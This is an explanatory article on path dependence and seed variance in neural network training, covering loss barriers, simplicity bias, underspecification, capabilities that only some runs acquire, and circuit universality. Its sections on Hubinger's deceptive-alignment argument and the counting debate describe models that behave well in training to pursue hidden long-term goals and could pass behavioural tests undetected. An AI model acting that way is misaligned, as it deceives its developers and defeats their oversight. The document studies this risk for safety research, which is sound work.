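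For a trained model, the decision-maker could be the whole training process, and the relevant parameter could be the reward that the developer specifies. Researchers could test whether that process is retargetable by retraining an agent several times with the rewards swapped among outcomes and checking whether its choices change accordingly, including in situations that did not occur in training.

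## Path dependence in training

Many sets of weights give about the same low loss, and the training objective does not determine which of them a run will reach. If models with these weights behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, a model's safety may depend on the random seed or on a training setting that nobody considered important.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, a small change to the training process can produce a model that generalizes very differently, but when it is low, training produces much the same model regardless of these details.

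### The strands of path dependence

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Hebbar and Hubinger list several aspects of path dependence, each of which leads to a different question about such an agent.

Variance across runs concerns whether agents trained with other seeds would also go right, or whether some would seek the coin. Sensitivity to setup concerns whether a second laboratory would get the same agent with slightly different code or a different learning rate. If the agents differ, they may form discrete clusters, such as coin-seekers and right-goers, or they may vary continuously. A circuit that detects the edge of the level early in training may survive to the end, or a better one may replace it. A researcher who tests the half-trained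 agent may or may not be able to predict what the finished agent will do.

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but they have no proof. They also point out that "consistency" can mean two things. Consistency between runs means that one finished model predicts another, while consistency over time means that a half-trained model predicts its own final state. All four combinations are possible:

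| | Runs end alike | Runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| **The midpoint predicts the end** | Every agent seeks the coin from early on | Half the agents seek the coin from early on, half go right, and none changes |
| **The midpoint does not predict the end** | Every agent goes right at first and later seeks the coin | Every agent goes right at first, and half later switch to the coin |

A developer who tests a model halfway through training relies on consistency over time, while one who applies a finished model's test results to another model relies on consistency between runs. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the two are inversely related, so that the more runs differ from each other, the more they keep their early properties.

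### How two runs separate

A model with a single weight shows how a tiny difference can grow. Suppose the model multiplies its input by w twice, so that it returns w²x, and training should teach it to return x. For an input of 1, the squared error is

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1 and peaks between them at w = 0. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient descent near zero moves the weight about 20 percent further from zero. A run that starts at 0.001 is within 1 percent of 1 after 50 steps, and a run that starts at −0.001 ends up near −1. A difference of 0.002 at the start therefore determines which minimum the run reaches. The same difference would have no lasting effect once the weight is close to 1, because each step there shrinks any deviation by about 40 percent.

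In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in real networks. Earlier experiments had trained copies of a network on data in different orders, which keeps adding new differences throughout training. Kwok and colleagues removed all the randomness. They trained an image classifier with about a million weights, made two copies of it at a chosen step and slightly changed one. They then trained both copies on the same pictures in the same order, with the hardware set to work deterministically. Without the change, the copies ended up identical, so any difference between them must have come from the change.

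A tiny change to a single weight at the start of training produced clearly different final networks. The change was much smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so same-seed reruns of a language model are also worth studying.

To measure the separation, the researchers averaged the two final networks weight by weight in varying proportions. They recorded how far the loss of this mixture rose above that of the two originals. With θ and θ′ for the two weight settings and α for the proportion:

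barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)]

In the one-weight model, the point halfway between 1 and −1 is w = 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Two networks with practically no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues introduced this kind of copying experiment in 2020, training the two copies with different data orders. Copies made early in training ended up with a barrier between them, but copies made after an initial unstable period did not.

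Kwok and colleagues found that the same changes caused much lower barriers when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training. At the halfway point, only a very large change, about a tenth of the size of the network's starting weights, produced any barrier. The one-weight model is too simple in one respect, because its runs separate exponentially near zero, while the distance between the real networks did not grow exponentially. The researchers do not know what determines how that distance grows.

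Training was more stable in wider, shallower networks and when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Even together, these measures did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes at the very beginning of training. Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning than networks that started from random weights, but longer pretraining did not always help. On two of five language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version of a BERT language model had the highest barriers. OLMo, a model with about a billion weights, showed a similar pattern when fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

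### What a loss barrier shows

Two networks separated by a loss barrier can behave identically. The one-weight model gives the same outputs at w = 1 and w = −1, although the barrier between them is 1. Large networks have many equivalent settings of their weights, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers in individual cases.

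Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, though a better matching method might succeed. The networks' internal representations also differed more after earlier and larger changes. In the image classifiers trained from random weights, averaging the outputs of the two copies improved accuracy more when their representations were less alike. This improvement shows that the copies sometimes gave different outputs.

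All the classifiers were right about 88 to 90 percent of the time, but two classifiers with 89 percent accuracy could agree on every picture or disagree on as many as 22 percent of them. We can't tell from these barriers how often two runs of a language model would disagree about refusing a request.

The training path can also affect how a network encodes features without changing which features it learns. In *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton compared networks that improved steadily with networks that "grokked", meaning that they began to generalize only long after fitting their training examples. On three simple tasks, both kinds of network learned the same features, but their encodings differed in efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

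### A bias towards simple functions

Some researchers think the path training takes matters little because training resembles a random draw from all the networks that fit the data. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions seem to have far more settings than complicated ones. Suppose a network has ten weights, each either on or off. A function that requires particular values for three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings compute it. A function that requires particular values for eight has only 4 settings. A random draw is 32 times as likely to produce the simpler function. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias.

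The idea was already the subject of *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, then tested on a larger scale whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, has the same bias. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. For a function that fits the training data S, they defined

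P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit S. This is the distribution a researcher would get by drawing random weights again and again and keeping only the networks that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues estimated it with an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. For comparison, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks in a typical experiment, each from new random weights, and counted how often each function appeared. Two networks counted as computing the same function if they gave the same label to every example in a test set.

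The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated across several architectures, datasets and versions of SGD. Functions that fitted the training data differed in P_B by up to hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly found the few most probable ones, which were simple and generalized well. Details such as batch size and optimizer had smaller effects.

Even if training matched P_B exactly, separate runs would not have to agree. Two independent runs find the same function with a probability of

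Σ P_B(f | S)²

If one function has a probability of 99 percent, two runs agree about 98 percent of the time. If two functions have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the runs agree only 52 percent of the time, even though the distribution doesn't depend on the path. Mingard and colleagues' result therefore supports consistency between runs only where one function dominates. Functions that agree on the test set may also differ on out-of-distribution inputs, where safety researchers most need to know whether runs agree.

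Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, qualify the comparison with random drawing. They think training probably does not sample exactly from this distribution, but they endorse a weaker hypothesis, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's size, while training may still favour some weight settings within it. They also estimate that random weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. Nobody could train a model by random drawing at those odds, but the hypothesis concerns only the relative sizes of regions.

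Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether randomly drawn networks generalize as well as trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the experiments where random networks did worse used at most 32 training examples, while those where they did as well used much larger datasets. They studied networks whose weights can take only two values and estimated how many weight settings reach each level of accuracy. The advantage of gradient-based training over random drawing generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 to 600 pictures. This supports the idea that architecture matters more when there is more data. But 600 pictures is still a very small dataset, and equal accuracy doesn't show that the two methods find the same functions.

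### Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it can pursue later. In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger argues that training will produce such models by default, whether path dependence is high or low.

In both cases, Hubinger assumes that training eventually becomes so demanding that a model must fully understand its developers' aims to do well. Three types of model could then do equally well. An internally aligned model has the developers' goal as its own. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in order to achieve an unrelated long-term goal. Because all three behave alike in training, their performance cannot determine which type emerges.

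If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how many changes each type requires and how much each change improves performance. Hubinger's argument for this case runs as follows:

1. Early in training, the model acquires rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right instead of seeking the coin.
2. Refining these substitutes brings diminishing returns, so the model learns how its training works before they become accurate. An internally aligned model would need the opposite order.
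3. The model now knows more about what its developers want than its goals reflect, so gradient descent can improve its performance by making it act on that knowledge.
4. To make the model corrigibly aligned, training must specify exactly whose wishes count and what they refer to, which takes many small corrections. To make it deceptively aligned, training only has to extend its existing goals into the long term. The model can then work out for itself that good behaviour will serve them.
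5. After that, any long-term goal leads to the same good behaviour in training, so gradient descent no longer corrects the goal.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which Hubinger supports by reasoning about plausible paths, not with measurements. Making a goal long-term may be a small change when described in words but a large change in a network's weights. Hubinger also acknowledges that there are other paths to each type of model.

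If path dependence is low, only the finished algorithm matters, so Hubinger compares the three types by simplicity and speed. All three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals. An internally aligned model must contain a full description of its goal, which may be complicated, and a corrigibly aligned model must contain an exact reference to that goal. A deceptively aligned model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, so a bias towards simplicity favours deception. A bias towards speed makes deception less likely, because a deceptive model must do extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. Hubinger expects simplicity to outweigh speed, because the smallest networks that can fit their training data tend to generalize badly and developers want models that generalize well.

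Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of Mingard and colleagues' findings. Those findings support a bias towards simple functions, but they do not show that a deceptive model is simple in the relevant sense. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith finds a different reason for such a bias more compelling, namely that a simpler algorithm leaves more weights free for other tasks that improve performance. Hubinger describes the talk as a simplified story and leaves open how strongly training would favour deception.

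### The counting argument

A related argument relies on counting. Only a few goals would make a model behave well because it shares its developers' aims, but almost any long-term goal could make it behave well to deceive them. Since deceptive models, which Carlsmith calls schemers, outnumber the others among possible models, training seems likely to produce a schemer.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot generalize. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

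19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

Almost all solutions that fit the training problems give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. Networks trained on this task still generalize to new problems, although counting the solutions suggests they would fail. Researchers have also deliberately trained networks that do fail in this way, fitting their training data almost perfectly but doing no better than chance on new data.

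Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to all possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

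In reply, Hubinger agreed that counting functions fails but said the argument should count weight settings instead. More weight settings produce a simple function than a complex one, as in the example with ten on-off weights, so this count is compatible with generalization. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity then amount to the same argument, because a shorter specification leaves more of a model's details free to vary.

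This reply answers the objection about generalization but does not show that training favours deception. Deceptive models would have to occupy more of the space of weights than aligned ones, or training would have to favour them for some other reason, and nobody has measured either. Belrose and Pope argue that the evidence suggests training disfavours deception. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it could misbehave without being caught. Byrnes answers a related objection, that deception is too complicated for training to find, by noting that the argument concerns powerful models that can already plan and deceive.

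Carlsmith prefers a more cautious version of the counting argument. He holds that because many goals could lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope reject this version too, and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against the counting argument is strong, but it doesn't justify such a low figure. Refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, and they only sketch the evidence about what networks tend to learn. The two sides also agree on more than the dispute suggests. Belrose's later paper with Scherlis supports the view that the sizes of regions of weight space largely determine what training finds, so the remaining disagreement is about which models occupy the larger regions.

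### What repeated runs could test

Researchers could test several of Hubinger's premises by training small models many times with different seeds. Under high path dependence, a deceptive model keeps whatever goal it had when it became deceptive, so if early goals vary by chance, different seeds should lead to different final goals. Under low path dependence, the final goals should be similar. To tell these goals apart, researchers would need situations in which they lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin in a new place.

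Saving each model at regular intervals would show whether models usually learn about their training process before their goals become accurate, and whether a model's goal halfway through training predicts its final one. Researchers could also test the simplicity premise. If it is correct, making the intended goal more complicated while keeping everything else the same should cause a larger share of runs to end in deception.

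Repeated runs of small models cannot show whether future training will be demanding enough to require a model to fully understand its developers' aims. If tests of those small models found no deception, the result would also be hard to interpret, because a few runs can easily miss a rare outcome, and a deceptive model that recognized the tests could pass them. Hubinger expects that tests which give a model what looks like a chance to misbehave would expose some early deceptive models but stop working on more capable ones. Researchers would then have to examine the models' internal workings.

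The answers may also differ between training processes. Hebbar and Hubinger expect them to vary by task and architecture, although they suspect some common factor exists. In the discussion of their essay, one reader pointed out that reinforcement learning often gives very different results with different seeds. Another noted that language models of many sizes develop circuits called induction heads at around the same point in training, which suggests low path dependence for that feature.

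A developer may be able to choose a training process partly for its degree of path dependence. If training runs reliably produce similar models, what the developer learns about one model is more likely to apply to the next, but retraining with a new random seed is unlikely to remove a flaw they share. If runs differ and keep their early properties, the developer could test several partway through and continue only the best.

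## Behaviour and capabilities across random seeds

When researchers retrain a language model and change only the random seed, the new model usually gets nearly the same average scores as the old one. But it answers many individual questions differently, and its behaviour may be completely different on inputs unlike its training data.

### Average scores

*PolyPythias* retrained five models from Pythia, a family of open language models, using nine new seeds for each. The models had 14 million to 410 million weights. Together with the originals, this made 50 runs, ten at each size. Every run took 143,000 steps and used the same collection of English text, but the seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into batches.

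At each model size, nearly all seeds produced models with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and these models improved at about the same points in training. Four of the eight tests are weak evidence of this similarity, because no model did better than guessing on them. The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal states. The classifiers' accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 of the models' training and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000, whatever the seed.

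Two of the ten largest models were exceptions, as their loss rose suddenly during training and their accuracy fell. To find out when these runs went wrong, the researchers used statistics of the weights at each checkpoint to sort training into five stages. Stable runs went through the stages in order, but the two outliers entered one stage too early and later fell back to a previous one. They left the normal sequence long before their test scores fell. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final accuracy reliably in this way, which is too late to save much computing. With only two bad runs out of ten, the true rate of such runs could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

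Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, repeated training at a much larger size. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting weights. Most of the final scores were close together:

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
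| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.8 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.0 |

The largest variation occurs on the shortest tests. On COPA, two points are just two questions.

These ten models saw their data in the same order, which probably leaves out much less than half of the randomness. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which tested models with 300 million weights, changing only the starting weights produced 93 percent of the variation in loss that came from changing both the starting weights and the data order. Changing only the data order produced 88 percent. These figures are rough because they come from five runs each, but they fit the finding of Kwok and colleagues that a tiny early change is enough to send a run to a different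 solution.

Other benchmarks and recipes are less stable. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights had very different accuracy on many benchmarks, even with the data order fixed, although HellaSwag was again fairly steady. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether it helps to begin training with artificial sequences. Without that first stage, three seeds had overall averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent, but their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, spread over 1.6 points. The apparent effect of the artificial sequences on BLiMP ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with one seed could have concluded either that they help or that they hurt.

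A difference in scores may also come more from the choice of test questions than from the models. If two models are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, one can still score higher on a particular set of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* separates this effect from real differences. It covers 1,000 runs for each of two sizes of BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases. For the smaller model, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. The seeds with the best 15 percent of scores on one set of questions were just 0.09 points better than average on another. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were better than others.

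### Individual predictions

Two models can each answer six out of ten questions correctly and give the same answer to only two of them. *PolyPythias* therefore also measures how often seeds agree, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, agreement between seeds (κ) was about 0.5. On a test with four options, chance agreement is about 25 percent if the models use all options equally often, so a κ of 0.5 means that models trained from two different seeds give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. κ had been higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, perhaps because all the models were still choosing the same wrong answers.

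Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full next-token probabilities. They took five of the ten seeds at each size and calculated the average KL divergence between them. The divergence went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the predictions reflect | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
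| 0 to 16 | Roughly equal probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Context, which each model begins to use differently | Rises sharply |
| From 2,000 | Context, used in increasingly similar ways by larger models | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models |

The models' loss fell throughout, even while they were growing apart. To see how this is possible, suppose the true probabilities of three possible next words are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and two models both start with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Later, one model gives 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, while the other gives 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25. Each model's divergence from the true probabilities has fallen from 0.33 to 0.08, but their divergence from each other has risen from 0 to 0.32.

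The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun, but larger models converged again. Larger models may converge because they fit the text better, and models that minimized the loss exactly would all make the same predictions.

Models trained from different seeds converged well on common words and function words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. An average over all tokens may therefore understate how much two models differ in the claims they make. Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text, and they note that the gradual increase in step size at the start of training may have affected the early phases.

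### Underspecification

The training loss pushes models trained with different seeds towards the same predictions on ordinary text, but not on inputs where several rules that fit the training data give different answers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

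One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs fit early case numbers equally well. But the equations predict that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 4.5 percent with the second. A program that fits β and D to early data will return one of many possible pairs, depending on where its search started.

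McCoy, Min and Linzen had already seen a similar effect in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), they fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test questions, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1 percent of the questions on average.

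The researchers then tested sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent across the 100 models, so the ability to tell a subject from an object varied from run to run. No model scored above 4 percent on pairs with a passive sentence, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", so this weakness was a regularity of the fine-tuning recipe.

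McCoy and colleagues suggested that the training loss has many equally attractive minima, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They found that the models relying on shared words and those using syntax lie in separate low-loss regions, with a barrier between them.

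McCoy and colleagues also expected more variation if pretraining were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT with five seeds and fine-tuning each result 20 times. One test measured whether the models associated occupations with gender, for example by rating "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 models did about equally well on the main task. On a related test with pronouns, models from the same pretraining run tended to be alike, so repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed part of the variation.

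The researchers found the same problem when they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. On ordinary pictures, accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated pictures, it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the run that scored best on ordinary pictures would not have helped.

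In medicine, such differences could affect patients. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models varied more on images from a camera type that was not in the training data. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions also varied in accuracy on particular skin types. For one type, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call this result exploratory.

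Some failures outside the training distribution come from the training data and objective rather than from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the objective favoured using them, and a new seed would probably have led to the same flaw.

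### Grammatical rules

The training data can determine whether a model learns the same rule in every run or one that depends on the seed. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied this by training small transformers to turn statements into questions. Every question in the training data was compatible with two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?", because the first auxiliary verb, "does", is also the main clause's.

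The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model that has learned the correct rule scores 100 percent on such sentences, and one that always moves the first auxiliary scores 0.

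The researchers trained models with 50 seeds on each of several datasets. Every model scored 100 percent on new sentences of the familiar kind, so that test showed no difference between them. On the unfamiliar kind, some runs settled at 0 or 100 percent, while the rest kept oscillating between the two rules during training.

Which rule the model learned depended on a second task in the training data, where the model repeated a statement. If none of these statements contained a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. If all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, some seeds learned one rule and some learned the other. The training questions fit both rules, so how the models generalized depended on data that seemed unrelated to the questions.

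The results also depended on how varied the repeated statements with such clauses were. When these statements had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the models memorized them and learned no general rule. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule. A developer who finds that a property varies by seed may therefore be able to make it consistent by changing the data. But these models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models that learn many tasks.

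In all these experiments, chance influences which of several equally successful rules a run learns, and the difference appears only on inputs where the rules give different outputs.

### Capabilities that only some runs acquire

Some capabilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size, and researchers disagree about why. Sceptics point out that strict scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80 percent of the time gets the whole answer right only 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, this rises to 60 percent.

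In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation. They argue that the probability that a run acquires the capability rises gradually with model size, but each run either acquires it or doesn't. Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they see a jump when a run first succeeds.

Suppose, for instance, that a model scores 90 percent on a test if it has acquired a capability and 10 percent if it hasn't. Three laboratories each train one model at every size:

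| Weights | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | Standard deviation | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 14 | 17 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 million | 20% | 26 | 32 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 400 million | 50% | 50 | 40 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 800 million | 80% | 74 | 32 | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| 1.6 billion | 95% | 86 | 17 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Lab A reports a breakthrough in a capability at 400 million weights, and Lab B reports one at 1.6 billion. In Lab C, the capability appears, disappears and returns as model size increases. All three labs used the same recipes, and the average performance over many seeds rises steadily with size.

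The average and standard deviation are misleading here. At 400 million weights, the average score is 50, but no model scores near 50. At 1.6 billion, 95 percent of models score 90 and the rest score 10. This gives an average of 86 and a standard deviation of 17, which on a bell curve would put many models close to 100 or even above it. The share of runs that succeed and the typical score of those runs are more informative. This also matters when testing for dangerous capabilities. If a training recipe has a 20 percent chance of producing such a capability, a developer who trains one model will usually find nothing, but each repetition of the recipe carries the same 20 percent risk.

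Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size. Networks with one layer never generalized to the longer numbers. From three layers on, a group of successful runs appeared, clearly separate from the failures. As the networks grew further, the most common score jumped, but the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

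Strict scoring can produce a false jump, so Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the correct answer. The runs still formed two groups, which means strict scoring does not explain this jump.

They also tested language models. Instead of repeating the pretraining, they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the last attention layer and the output weights with random values, and continued training with 80 different seeds. With a data mix that contained 10 percent multiple-choice questions, the models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it had not learned to answer in the required format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. Nearly all the models with 1.5 billion weights scored around the guessing level or above. These runs shared most of their starting weights, so they are weaker evidence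 than full retraining would be.

Larger networks do not always behave more alike across runs. In one question-formation experiment, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 percent on sentences that distinguish the two rules. Most six-layer networks scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

### Why some runs miss a capability

In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues published *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, a study of models that differed from the start of pretraining. They used the ten Pythia seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, a model saw a sequence of numbers and then most of the same sequence again, and had to predict the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 million and at 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned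 it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

When a model acquired the ability, its probability for the correct answer rose abruptly from one checkpoint to the next. At the same time, some attention heads began to concentrate on the relevant earlier tokens. To test whether this shift caused the improvement, the researchers copied the attention patterns of a few heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving its weights unchanged. Copying the patterns of 16 heads restored most of the ability, so the earlier model could already use the information in those tokens but had not yet learned to attend to them.

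An artificial task shows why a model can take so long to learn where to attend. The model receives 16 random bits and must predict whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone. Only one of the 560 possible sets of three is right, and attending to any other gives predictions no better than guessing. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time, then falls abruptly when some attention heads start attending to the right positions. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the heads towards those positions from the start, the model learned the task almost at once.

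Giving a model more attention heads also helped, and the researchers suspect that each head searches for the pattern separately. If each head had an independent 5 percent chance of finding it, the chance that at least one head did so would be

1 − 0.95^H

where H is the number of heads. This gives 19 percent for 4 heads, 56 percent for 16 and 96 percent for 64. Real heads are not independent, and some tasks need several heads to work together, but the calculation shows how the chance of success could rise smoothly with size while each run still improves abruptly.

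### Evidence from larger models

Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to more sophisticated capabilities or to models with more than a billion weights. The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained provide some indirect evidence. If one of the ten had scored 20 points below the others on a benchmark, the standard deviation on that benchmark would have been at least 6 points. The largest standard deviation was about 2 points, so none of the benchmarks split the models this way. But if half the models had a skill that affected only one question in a hundred, this would add just half a point to the standard deviation, too little to notice in the averages. The benchmarks also tested only capabilities, not refusals or other dispositions.

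On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, all ten models still scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. When Madaan and colleagues trained a single model with 13 billion weights for longer, its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens. With only one run, they could not tell whether other seeds would have improved at the same point.

Large experiments with several seeds remain rare. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026) reports three seeds for most configurations, at sizes up to 3.1 billion weights, and describes such repetition as uncommon. In one configuration with 1.3 billion weights, two runs succeeded and the third diverged (its training broke down). *SPICE* (November 2026) uses one seed per configuration and cites several recent pretraining studies that do the same. Three seeds are enough to show that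 a recipe often breaks down, but if 20 percent of runs acquire a capability, there is a 51 percent chance that none of the three will have it.

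## Learned circuits across training runs

Models from two training runs may give the same answers but compute them differently. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a model's internal workings, partly to find dangerous tendencies that the model might hide in tests of its behaviour. This analysis takes a lot of work, so it matters whether a circuit found in a model from one run also exists in models from others.

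In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that separately trained networks often learn the same features and circuits, a hypothesis called universality. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a network represents, usually as a direction in its internal state. If the hypothesis is true, researchers could build a catalogue of circuits, like a periodic table, and use it for new models. Otherwise, they would have to analyse every important model from scratch.

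### Four senses of "the same"

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four kinds of universality:

| Sense | Two networks match if |
|---|---|
| Functional | they give the same output for every input |
| Algorithmic | they reach it by the same steps |
| Representational | their internal states contain the same information |
| Implementation | their individual components do the same jobs |

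Suppose two networks each receive two whole numbers and report whether the sum is even. Network A adds the numbers and checks the total. Network B checks whether each number is odd and compares the results. A and B always give the same answer, but they use different algorithms, and only A's internal state contains the total.

Network B has one unit for each of the two numbers. The units' values, x and y, are 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one. Network C stores x + y in one unit and x − y in another. C's two values determine x and y, so B and C contain the same information, but neither of C's units stores x or y alone.

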